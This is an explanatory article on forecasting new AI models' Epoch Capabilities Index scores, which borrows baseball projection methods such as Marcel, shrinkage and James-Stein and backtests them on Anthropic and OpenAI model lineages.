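# Forecasting the benchmark scores of new AI models from earlier results

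## What exactly is being forecast, and from what record?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, such as school arithmetic problems or bugs to repair in real software. A model's score is the share of those tasks that it completes. Forecasting a score means estimating that share before anyone has published it, usually from the scores of earlier models.

The borrowing from baseball has an obvious weakness, because a player who returns in spring is the same person who stopped in autumn, a few months older, while a new generation of an AI model (one release in a developer's sequence) is a different system from its predecessor. The developer may have trained a new network from scratch or reworked an existing one, and the name seldom shows which. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, recently published figures on how well its models predict unseen text. That ability reflects pretraining,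 the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of writing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. Yet they are 27 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score per model that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates from many benchmarks. The commentary attributes most of the progress between the two models to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. The text-prediction figures are rough, since OpenAI measured them on little text, but they suggest that different generations owed their gains to different causes.

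### Three targets

Someone who asks how good the next models will be may want to know the score of a named successor, the best score that any model reaches by a given date, or the average score of new releases. These can change by different amounts in the same month. Epoch AI's ECI table of 1 September 2026 lists twelve models released in July 2026. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 161.59, 3.86 points above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The frontier, the best score reached by any released model up to a given date, stayed at the 162.48 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The twelve models averaged 154.7, compared with 151.4 for June's seven releases.

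Part of that rise in the average comes from the mix of developers and models in each month's releases. OpenAI released three strong models on a single day in July, while June's short list of releases included several weaker models from other developers. An average of new releases can therefore rise or fall without any developer's models getting better or worse.

To forecast the score of a model's successor, a forecaster has to decide which new model counts as the successor to which old one before the scores come out. In July, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, which scored 161.06, 158.86 and 156.21. GPT-5.5 had scored 158.67, so the change between generations was a gain of 2.4 points, a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 2.5, depending on which version is treated as the successor.

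A frontier forecast doesn't require a model lineage, but the number of releases matters, because the frontier is the highest score among all of them and one developer's disappointing model cannot lower it. In one snapshot of the prediction market Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders put about 28% on a final value below 170 and another 28% on 170 to 175. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which makes a lower final value very unlikely. A lower value is still possible because the question resolves on the scores Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, and those can change for models already on the list.

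### Percentages, odds and the logit

Models of different ability can get nearly the same percentage score when that score is close to 0% or 100%. In the extreme case Epoch AI describes, a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. In an older Epoch AI data set, GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3-8B both score 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, although their ECI scores differ by nine points. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B score 92% and 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although their ECI scores differ by six points.

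The usual remedy is to work with odds. If p is the share of tasks that a model completes, its odds are p/(1 − p), the number of successes per failure. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds from 1 to 3. A rise from 90% to about 96.4%, or 27 tasks in 28, also triples them, from 9 to 27, although it covers little more than 6 percentage points instead of 25.

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a logit back into a percentage. A forecaster can convert old scores to logits, project from there and convert back, and the answer will always lie between 0% and 100%. Suppose the last generation went from 50% to 75% and a forecaster expects a gain of the same size for a model now at 90%. Adding 25 percentage points would give an impossible 115%. The gain from 50% to 75% tripled the odds, which raised the logit from 0 to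 ln 3, about 1.10. Tripling the odds adds the same amount wherever a model starts, so the forecast raises the new model's logit from 2.20 to 3.30, which converts back to 96.4%.

The logit exaggerates chance differences between scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, one extra success takes a model from 98% to 99% and doubles its odds, while the same extra success at 50% raises them by 4%. A perfect score has no finite logit. Using the logit also assumes that the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, which is often false. Guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and a test with faulty questions may have a ceiling well below 100%. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI rescales such scores before using them, so that guessing counts as zero and the highest attainable score counts as one. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 100%, a raw score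 of 62.5% becomes 50%.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI extends the same S-shaped curve to many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed the underlying model, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the version now in use. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI model has a capability, measured by its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Difficulty is on the same scale as capability and is the capability at which a model should score 50%. Slope is how fast scores rise with capability around that midpoint. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them needs only a little more capability to do most of them.

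Taking the logit of both sides gives a straight line, logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty), so each extra ECI point adds the same amount to the logit, whatever the starting score. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. With a single benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, capability would be the logit of the score.

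Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together from a large table of scores. This is possible because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and C both have scores on another, then B links A to C even if A and C share no benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks using least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme estimates. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now fits it by Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. It publishes the mean of that range as the ECI, with a 90% interval. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry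 (2026) says the change makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and the models directly comparable.

The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so a rise in the ECI over time does not come from a built-in assumption of progress. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are informative. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own test runs, others from independent leaderboards and others from developers, who may publish only their best results, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ*. Where a model has several scores on the same benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI takes the highest. In Epoch AI's older data set, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 40% on OTIS Mock AIME in its plain setting and 69% with a large allowance for working through the problem first.

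The equation does not fix the scale, so researchers have to choose one. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5, in its high setting, at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A value of 150 therefore has meaning only in relation to other values on the scale, which has no maximum. Anywhere on this scale, if one model is 10 points above another, its odds of success are about 8 times as high on ARC-AGI and a little over 2 times as high on WeirdML.

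A single overall score also doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering with 167.

Old values change because Epoch AI refits all the models and benchmarks together. If a new benchmark shows a model to be stronger than its earlier scores implied, the fit raises that model's capability, rates the older benchmarks on which it did badly as harder, and raises other models that did well on them. OpenAI's o3-pro stood at 148.75 in one edition from Epoch AI and at 147.51 in the table of September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.06 in that table and 162 in Lee's comparison, published after Astra came out. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 140.63 in the older data set to 144.44 in the September table,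 though part of that rise probably comes from a change in bookkeeping, since the older data listed each setting as a separate entry. Gains between generations are often only 2 to 4 points, so a one-point revision matters, and a forecaster should note which edition the numbers came from.

### Measuring the misses

The simplest forecast is that a new model will score exactly what its predecessor scored. This last-value forecast needs only the predecessor's score, so it is the natural baseline for more complex methods. If a method can't beat it on the same cases, the added complexity hasn't improved the forecast.

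Forecasters can compare methods without waiting for new models by backtesting, which means fitting each method to results up to a past date and scoring its predictions of later results. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose an unfavourable date, September 2024, and fitted a straight line to the frontier up to then. Its predictions for the following year were slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off. A strict backtest of ECI forecasts should also use the ECI values as they stood at the cut-off, because later editions draw on scores that nobody had at the time.

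OpenAI's main GPT-5 models are a small example. The values come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, and each miss is the actual score minus the predicted score.

| New model | Last-value forecast | Actual ECI | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 150.00 | 149.63 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 149.63 | 153.31 | +3.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 153.31 | 156.49 | +3.18 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their signs. Here it is (0.37 + 3.68 + 3.18)/3, or 2.41 points. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, which is 2.82. It is never smaller than the mean absolute error, and the gap grows when a few misses are much larger than the rest. Bias is the average with the signs kept, (−0.37 + 3.68 + 3.18)/3, or +2.16. A positive bias means that the forecasts were too low on average. Here it is close to the mean absolute error because both large misses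 are positive. The one negative miss is too small to be evidence of a decline, since the 90% interval for GPT-5.1, 148.55 to 150.84, includes GPT-5's score.

These figures depend on which models the lineage includes. The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.22 and came out between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Including it gives four forecast errors instead of three, the last of them only 0.27, and lowers the mean absolute error to 1.81. The figures also depend on the target. Within one edition of the ECI, the frontier never falls, so a last-value forecast of it is never too high, and the forecast's bias always equals its mean absolute error.

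## How do weighted blending and shrinkage work, and why do they suit baseball players?

The last-value forecast does badly for baseball players because one season's record mixes ability with luck. A hitter's batting average is his hits divided by his at-bats (turns to bat, excluding walks and a few other outcomes), so .300 means a hit in 30% of at-bats. Over 500 at-bats, a hitter whose true rate is .270 will reach .300 by luck about one season in 15, and a forecast of .300 for his next season will probably be too high.

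Forecasters correct for luck in two ways. A weighted blend averages several past seasons and counts the recent ones more. Shrinkage moves the result towards the average of all players, and further for players with short records.

### Marcel, step by step

The best-known method that combines weighted blending and shrinkage is Marcel, by the baseball analyst Tom Tango. He described it in a few lines in *Marcel, The Monkey, Forecasting System* (TangoTiger, 2003). It is named after the monkey in the television series *Friends* because it is meant to use as little intelligence as possible. Baseball-Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System* quotes Tango calling it the "minimum level of competence" to expect from a forecaster.

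For a hitter, last season gets a weight of 5, the season before it 4 and the one before that 3. The league average gets a weight of 2. Take a hitter who had 600 plate appearances (all his turns to bat, walks included) in each of the last three seasons and hit .300, .280 and .260, with the most recent season first. If the league average is .250, the forecast is

(5 × .300 + 4 × .280 + 3 × .260 + 2 × .250)/14 = (1.50 + 1.12 + 0.78 + 0.50)/14 = .279

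His three seasons alone would give .283, so the league average pulls the forecast down by about .005. The last step adjusts for age. At 28 or 29, the forecast stays at .279. A hitter who is 27 or younger gets 5% more, about .293, and one who is 30 or older gets 5% less, about .265.

The simple weights work here because every season had 600 plate appearances. In general each season counts in proportion to its length, as Powers (2024), in *Projections*, makes explicit:

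forecast = (5n₁x₁ + 4n₂x₂ + 3n₃x₃ + 2 × 600 × m)/(5n₁ + 4n₂ + 3n₃ + 2 × 600)

Here x₁ is the player's average last season, n₁ is his plate appearances that season, x₂ and x₃ are his averages for the two seasons before, and m is the league average. The league average always gets 1,200 units of weight. The example hitter's own averages get 7,200, so the league average makes up 14% of his forecast. For a hitter with the same three averages but only 100 plate appearances a season, they get 1,200 units, so the league average makes up half of his forecast and lowers it to .267. A player with no record gets the league average.

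The flat 5% for age is crude, and TangoTiger himself thought the youngest players should get more. A better age curve is hard to estimate because weak players disappear from the data. Powers describes two common methods that err in opposite directions. Comparing players of different ages makes the curve look too flat, because only the most talented play in the major leagues when very young or very old. Following the same players from one season to the next makes the decline look too steep, because players who had an unlucky season often lose their spots before they can recover.

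### Why moving towards the average reduces error

Suppose that players' true abilities have an average of m and a variance of τ². A player's record x is his ability plus luck, and the luck has an average of zero, a variance of σ² and no relation to ability. A forecaster uses the rule m + b(x − m), where b is the weight on the player's own record. With b = 1 the rule repeats the record, and with b = 0 it gives everyone the group average. The expected squared error in estimating ability is

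(1 − b)²τ² + b²σ²

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between players, and the second is the cost of mistaking luck for ability. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best weight:

b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If both variances equal 1, the best weight is one half and the expected squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for either repeating the record or using the group average. In general, the minimum expected squared error is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is always smaller than either variance. Using b gives the best straight-line rule. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, no rule of any form has a lower expected squared error.

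Luck averages out over more attempts, so if one attempt has noise variance s², the average of n attempts has noise variance s²/n. The weight on the player's own record becomes n/(n + c), where c = s²/τ². This c is the number of attempts at which the player's record and the group average should get equal weight. In Marcel it is 300 plate appearances over three seasons, because Marcel gives each of the player's plate appearances an average weight of 4 and gives the league average a total weight of 1,200. TangoTiger used the same constant for every statistic to keep the method short, although he would have preferred to shrink each one by a different amount. Powers suggests trying a grid of values on past seasons and keeping the one that predicts best.

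Older seasons count for less because ability changes. If last season's record measures a player's latest ability with variance σ², and ability changes between seasons by a random amount with variance q, then the record from the season before measures that latest ability with variance σ² + q. The best blend weights each record by the inverse of its variance, so the older season should count σ²/(σ² + q) times as much as the newer one. TangoTiger chose Marcel's weights by fitting them to past results. Their ratio of 4 to 5 would be right if q were a quarter of σ². For a .250 hitter with 600 at-bats a season, that means a typical change in ability of about .009 a year, which seems plausible. The older season should get less weight if ability changes faster, and more if the records are noisier, because noise makes the change in ability matter less by comparison. Powers says the opposite about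 noise, which looks like a slip.

### James-Stein and empirical Bayes

Nobody knows the variance of ability or the true group average, so a forecaster has to estimate both from the players' records. Take P players whose records all have the same noise variance σ². Let S be the sum of the squared distances between each record and the average record. The James-Stein estimator, in the version that shrinks towards the players' own average, uses the weight

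b = 1 − (P − 3)σ²/S

or zero if that is negative. Real differences and luck both add to S, so a spread no wider than luck would produce leads to almost complete shrinkage. If abilities follow a normal distribution, (P − 3)σ²/S equals σ²/(τ² + σ²) on average, and the formula is an estimate of the best weight derived above.

With four or more players, this method has a lower expected total squared error than the unadjusted records whatever the players' true abilities are, even if those abilities don't follow a normal distribution or resemble one another. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and normal, with a known variance that is the same for every player. The guarantee covers only the total error, so an exceptional hitter may get a worse estimate than his own record would have given, while the gains on other players more than make up for it.

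Empirical Bayes also assumes that players' abilities are independent draws from one common distribution. The forecaster estimates that distribution from all the records, then treats it as known when estimating each player's ability. If the assumption holds, the average error approaches the lowest achievable as the number of players grows. The method also handles records of different lengths, because each player's weight depends on the noise variance of his own record. The low average error is not guaranteed if the assumption is false, for example if players with long records differ in ability from players with short ones.

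In the 1970s the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris demonstrated the James-Stein estimator on 18 players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of it. Because the players all had the same number of at-bats, their early averages were nearly equally noisy, as the theory requires. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) tested the methods on a whole league, where players' numbers of at-bats vary widely.

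### Brown's test on the 2005 season

Brown used major-league records from April to June 2005 to predict batting averages from July to the start of October. He fitted the methods to the 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in the first half and scored them on the 499 who also had at least 11 in the second. Before fitting, he converted H hits in N at-bats to arcsin √((H + 1/4)/(N + 1/2)). On this scale the noise variance is about 1/(4N) whatever the player's ability, so it is known in advance.

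Even a forecaster who knew every player's true ability would miss some second-half averages because of luck. Brown subtracted this unavoidable error from each method's total squared error, then divided the result by the same quantity for a forecast that repeats each player's first-half average. A ratio of 0.5 means the method had half as much remaining error as that forecast.

| Method | All players | Position players | Pitchers |
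|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted first-half average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group average for everyone | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Empirical Bayes, method of moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Empirical Bayes, maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |
| Full Bayes, harmonic prior | 0.884 | 0.391 | 0.128 |
| James-Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |

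The two parametric versions of empirical Bayes assume a normal distribution of ability but estimate its average and variance differently. The nonparametric version estimates the shape of the distribution from the records. The harmonic prior averages over many possible values of the group average and variance instead of using a single estimate of each.

The unadjusted average came last in every column. Predicting the same number for all 499 players, regardless of their individual records, worked better. The best method for the whole league, nonparametric empirical Bayes, roughly halved the error. It did well because the league contains two kinds of hitter. Pitchers, whom teams choose for their throwing, averaged .153 in the first half, while position players (everyone else) averaged .255. The nonparametric method partly separated the low group using the records and did not pull its estimates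 all the way up towards the others.

Separating pitchers from position players by hand helped more. With a separate average for each group, the ratio for the whole league must lie between 0.127 and 0.378, which is better than the ratio for any method that treated the league as one group. Within each group, the more complex methods improved little on the group average. Brown's simulations suggest that the order of the six better methods could easily change in another season, though the unadjusted average was undoubtedly worse than all six.

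Two of the shrinkage methods, maximum likelihood and the harmonic prior, did worse than the group average on the full league. Brown attributes this mainly to a correlation between ability and at-bats, since managers give good hitters more chances. Position players had about 158 at-bats each in the first half and pitchers about 25, and better position players also tended to have more than weaker ones. The maximum-likelihood method estimates the variance of ability mostly from players with long records. Those players were mostly good hitters with similar averages, so the method estimated too small a variance and pulled almost everyone to nearly the same value. That value was also too high, about .266 when converted back to a batting average, compared with about .237 for the simple average of all players. The harmonic prior failed in much the same way. The method of moments counts players more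 equally, so it found a larger variance and shrank less. When Brown weighted errors by first-half at-bats, which emphasizes regular players, maximum likelihood and the harmonic prior improved to ratios of about 0.60.

Marcel has a milder form of this weakness, because it pulls players with short records towards a league average that mostly reflects regular players. A reader of TangoTiger's post pointed out that hitters with 100 to 200 at-bats averaged about .240, while those with more than 500 averaged about .285. TangoTiger considered a lower target but thought he would probably keep the league average, partly because reviewers usually score only players with at least 300 plate appearances.

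How much shrinkage helps depends on how much data each player has. In Brown's test with one month of records, the group average had a quarter of the error of the unadjusted average. With five months of records for position players, that ratio was 0.955, and James-Stein had the lowest ratio, 0.808. The ratio changes because, as derived above, predicting that a player will repeat his record has an expected error of σ², which falls as at-bats accumulate, while predicting the group average has an expected error of τ², which doesn't. For position players, the first half's noise was three times the variance of ability, so a position player would need three half-seasons before his own average predicted as well as the group average, and a pitcher would need nearly seven.

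### Marcel against more elaborate systems

Marcel's simple steps provide most of the improvement over a last-value forecast. FanGraphs' *2014 Projection Review (Updated)* compares about 20 forecasting systems on 141 hitters. Repeating the previous season's home-run total gave a root mean square error of 9.39 home runs. Marcel's error was 7.62 and the best system's was 7.07, so Marcel achieved about three-quarters of the best system's improvement. For batting average, Marcel reduced the error from .033 to .027. Across all the statistics, it ranked second by root mean square error but only sixteenth by R², a measure that ignores errors common to all players. It predicted the general level of hitting well, but the differences between players less well.

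In *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling of Hitting Performance in Baseball*, Jensen, McShane and Wyner built a much more complex model from 10,280 player-seasons. It uses age, position and home ballpark, and estimates whether a player belongs to an elite group of home-run hitters. They compared its predictions of 2006 home runs for 118 leading hitters with those of Marcel and PECOTA, a commercial system that matches players to similar past careers.

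| System | Root mean square error | Median absolute error | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | 7.33 | 4.40 | 41% of players |
| PECOTA | 7.11 | 4.68 | 28% |
| Marcel | 7.82 | 4.41 | 31% |

Jensen and colleagues' model has a root mean square error 6% lower than Marcel's and a median error 0.01 home runs lower, so their claim that it "completely dominates" Marcel is too strong. The advantage was largest for players aged 26 or younger, but there were only eight of them. In a separate test on 559 players, the full model's root mean square error was 5.30, compared with 8.24 for repeating the previous year's total. That comparison favors the model because it was given each player's actual number of at-bats in 2006, while the repeated total took no account of changes in playing time.

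Marcel's accuracy is still close to that of newer systems. Henry Druschel, writing for Beyond the Box Score, tested four systems on 545 hitters in the 2015 season. On a measure of overall batting, scaled to the league average, the mean absolute error was .088 for Steamer, .094 for Marcel, .104 for PECOTA and .106 for ZiPS. The sample included 56 players with no major-league record, and Marcel forecast exactly average batting for all of them. Its error on overall batting for these players was still the lowest of the four, .001 below that of ZiPS.

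In FanGraphs' *2024 Projection Review*, Marcel ranked 18th of 22 entries for batting average, but the entries were close together. Its root mean square error was .0420, compared with .0413 for Steamer, .0407 for ZiPS and .0388 for the average of the systems. Marcel came second for home runs and tied for first on runs scored and runs batted in, largely because its simple formula for playing time was more accurate than the others' more detailed estimates.

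The average of the systems was also the most accurate in FanGraphs' *Reviewing OOPSY's Debut Season* (2025), which leaves Marcel out. The differences between systems look so small partly because luck in the forecast season adds to every system's error, and no method can remove it. But Marcel is still a hard baseline to beat by much, at least for established hitters.

### The four conditions

These methods work for hitters for four reasons. The first is that the same player comes back to bat, so one ability lies behind both the old record and the new one. Without that connection, we could use a record to learn about the group but not about the next individual. A newly trained AI model may preserve the connection only in part.

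A hitter's ability also changes slowly. Brown compared the two halves of the season for 496 players and found little more difference than luck would produce. Over ten-day periods, 32 of 419 regular players showed more variation than luck explains, but such streaks largely average out over a month or more. Ability changes enough between seasons to justify giving recent results more weight, but not so much that a season from three years ago stops being useful.

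The group's batting average barely changes. In Brown's data it went from .240 in the first half to .237 in the second. A weighted blend with shrinkage depends on this stability because it is an average of past results, and before any age adjustment it can't exceed the highest of them. That limit makes sense for a hitter, because his best season was probably lucky. If the whole league improved by 10% a year, the forecasts would all be too low, and giving old seasons more weight would make them worse.

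Finally, sampling noise is large compared with the real differences between players. In his simulations of position players, Brown used a variance of ability at which a hitter's own record and the group average should get equal weight after about 227 at-bats, not far from Marcel's 300 plate appearances. At that rate, a hitter's own record gets 41% of the weight after 158 at-bats. After 10,000 at-bats, it would get 98%, and shrinkage would make almost no difference.

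## What happens when the same formulas are applied to successive AI models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a Marcel-style projection on successive AI models. The nearest published test uses similar formulas but keeps the model fixed and changes only the text, for example from one year's patents to the next. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how well a model's accuracy on older items predicts its accuracy on newer ones, using 19 open-source models and 12 collections of dated test items.

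Results still became less useful for prediction as they aged. Predicting from the latest year's result alone gave a mean absolute error about one-third lower than predicting from the average of all past results. The reduction was about one-fifth with monthly results and 45% on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. With monthly results, however, every method that modeled the whole series did better than the latest value alone. One of these methods was simple exponential smoothing, which averages past results with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back, much as Marcel's do. A month contains fewer test items than a year, so luck probably matters more and averaging helps, as it does in baseball.

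*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecasts the scores of new models and backtests six methods on 38 models. The methods start from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, and none blends the scores of its predecessors.

The results below are therefore a new calculation, not a published finding. All scores come from Epoch AI's ECI table of 1 September 2026.

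### Two lineages and ten forecasts

One lineage is Anthropic's Opus models: Claude 3 Opus, then Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. The other is OpenAI's main reasoning models: o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Marcel's blend needs three predecessors, so the forecasts begin with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025. This leaves five models to forecast in each lineage.

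Claude Opus 5 shows how the three methods work. Its last three predecessors scored 157.73, 155.93 and 154.98, with the most recent first, so the blend is

(5 × 157.73 + 4 × 155.93 + 3 × 154.98)/12 = 156.44

Opus 5 actually scored 161.59, a miss of +5.15. The last-value forecast is 157.73, a miss of +3.86.

The third method adds drift, the average gain per unit of time, to the last value. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.64 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025, a gain of 13.36 points in 329 days, or 14.8 points a year. Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8, so the drift adds 2.31 points and the forecast is 160.04, a miss of +1.55. All ten forecasts use this same rate, which is calculated from two models released before the first target model.

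Marcel's age adjustment, which raises a young hitter's forecast by 5%, doesn't work for ECI scores. A percentage of an ECI score isn't meaningful, because Epoch AI chose the zero point of the scale. Adding 5% to a forecast of 156.44 would raise it by 7.8 points, but if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same rule would raise it by only 2.8. Drift replaces the age adjustment as the only step that can raise a forecast above every past score.

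In the table, the number in parentheses is the miss, actual minus predicted. The days run from the predecessor's release to the new model's.

| New model | Days | Actual ECI | 5/4/3 blend | Last value | Last value plus drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 | 149.97 | 139.48 (+10.49) | 144.44 (+5.53) | 148.95 (+1.02) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 154.98 | 146.39 (+8.59) | 149.97 (+5.01) | 152.93 (+2.05) |
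| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 155.93 | 150.68 (+5.25) | 154.98 (+0.95) | 157.82 (−1.89) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 157.73 | 154.12 (+3.61) | 155.93 (+1.80) | 157.64 (+0.09) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 161.59 | 156.44 (+5.15) | 157.73 (+3.86) | 160.04 (+1.55) |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 149.63 | 147.19 (+2.44) | 150.00 (−0.37) | 153.98 (−4.35) |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 153.31 | 149.11 (+4.20) | 149.63 (+3.68) | 150.77 (+2.54) |
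| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 156.49 | 151.26 (+5.23) | 153.31 (+3.18) | 156.72 (−0.23) |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 158.67 | 153.72 (+4.95) | 156.49 (+2.18) | 158.48 (+0.19) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 161.06 | 156.60 (+4.46) | 158.67 (+2.39) | 161.80 (−0.74) |
| Mean absolute error | | | 5.44 | 2.90 | 1.47 |
| Root mean square error | | | 5.88 | 3.30 | 1.93 |
| Bias | | | +5.44 | +2.82 | +0.02 |

The blend forecast was too low all ten times, and its average error was almost twice that of the last-value forecast. Adding drift to the last-value forecast roughly halved its error. None of the ten blend forecasts fell inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for the new model's score, compared with four of the last-value forecasts and six of the drift forecasts. The drift forecast's errors are often no larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

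The blend's forecasts were too low for all ten new models, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score that goes into it. Nine of the ten models scored above all three of their predecessors, so their forecasts were certain to be too low. Only GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5, could have been forecast too high.

The near-zero bias of the drift method is partly luck. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by 17.7 points a year from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5, while those of OpenAI's models rose by 12.0 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The method's drift of 14.8 points a year is between these two rates, so its forecasts were too low on average for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI, and the errors cancelled out. The worst drift forecast was for GPT-5.1. It added four points for the 98 days since GPT-5, but GPT-5.1 scored no higher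 than GPT-5.

However, the advantage over the last-value forecast doesn't depend much on the exact drift rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 132.97 to 138.02, so the drift could be from 13.3 to 18.9 points a year. The mean absolute error is 1.5 at the lower rate and 1.6 at the higher one. Even at 6 points a year, the slope of Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning, the error is 2.1.

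### Why the blend falls behind

Suppose each generation scores g points more than the one before it, and the next model will score T. Its three predecessors scored T − g, T − 2g and T − 3g, so the blend is

T − g × (5 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 3)/12 = T − (22/12)g ≈ T − 1.83g

When scores rise by the same amount each generation, the blend therefore predicts the score from 1.83 generations before the target, so it is too low by 1.83 times the gain per generation. The last-value forecast is too low by one generation's gain. The average gain over the ten targets was 2.82 points, which would make the blend too low by 5.17 points on average. It was actually too low by 5.44 points.

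The two figures differ because the gains were uneven. Write g₁ for the gain from the last predecessor to the new model, g₂ for the gain before that and g₃ for the one before that. The blend's miss is then exactly

g₁ + (7/12)g₂ + (3/12)g₃

The newest gain counts in full because no earlier model's score includes it. The two older scores, which together carry 7/12 of the weight, also lack g₂, and the oldest score, which carries 3/12, lacks g₃ as well.

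For Claude Opus 4.5, the three terms are 5.53, 0.83 and 4.13. The third comes from the 16.5-point jump between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released almost 15 months apart. The blend was still missing a quarter of that jump two releases later. Over the other nine targets, the blend's mean absolute error is 4.88.

For GPT-5.1 the terms are −0.37, +1.71 and +1.10. The model scored slightly lower than GPT-5, but the blend was still 2.44 points too low because it did not yet fully reflect the earlier gains from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5. The blend would have been too high only if GPT-5.1 had scored more than 2.81 points below GPT-5.

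Different weights can shorten the lag but can't remove it. The lecture notes *Projections* generalize Marcel by giving the latest season a weight of 1, the one before it w and the one before that w², with w between 0 and 1. Applied to model generations on a steady trend, this blend has a lag of

(1 + 2w + 3w²)/(1 + w + w²)

Marcel's weights are close to w = 0.8, which gives a lag of 1.85 generations. The lag is 1.57 with w = 0.5 and approaches 1 as w approaches 0. On these ten targets, w = 0 works best, which makes the blend identical to the last-value forecast.

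In baseball, older seasons are worth including because they help average out luck. With AI models, that benefit is small compared with the error added by out-of-date scores. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the misses around it. The squared bias makes up 85% of the mean squared error for the blend, 73% for the last-value forecast, and almost none for the forecast with drift.

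### Shrinkage towards other models

Full Marcel also pulls the blend towards a group average, with a weight of 2 against the 12 for the player's own seasons. The natural counterpart of the league is the set of models that developers have recently released. In the three months before Opus 5, from 24 April to 23 July 2026, Epoch AI's table has 24 models, with an average ECI of 151.88. The forecast becomes

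(12 × 156.44 + 2 × 151.88)/14 = 155.79

This raises the miss from 5.15 to 5.80. The blend was already too low, and the group average was lower still.

The 24 models are a mixed group, ranging from Mistral Medium 3.5 at 142.51 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.48, and they include cheap, fast models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that do not compete with Opus. Brown's baseball test had a similar problem when it treated pitchers and position players as one group. But a group of models more like Opus would not have corrected the forecast. Even pulling it towards 162.48, the best score among the 24, would have left it 4.3 points too low.

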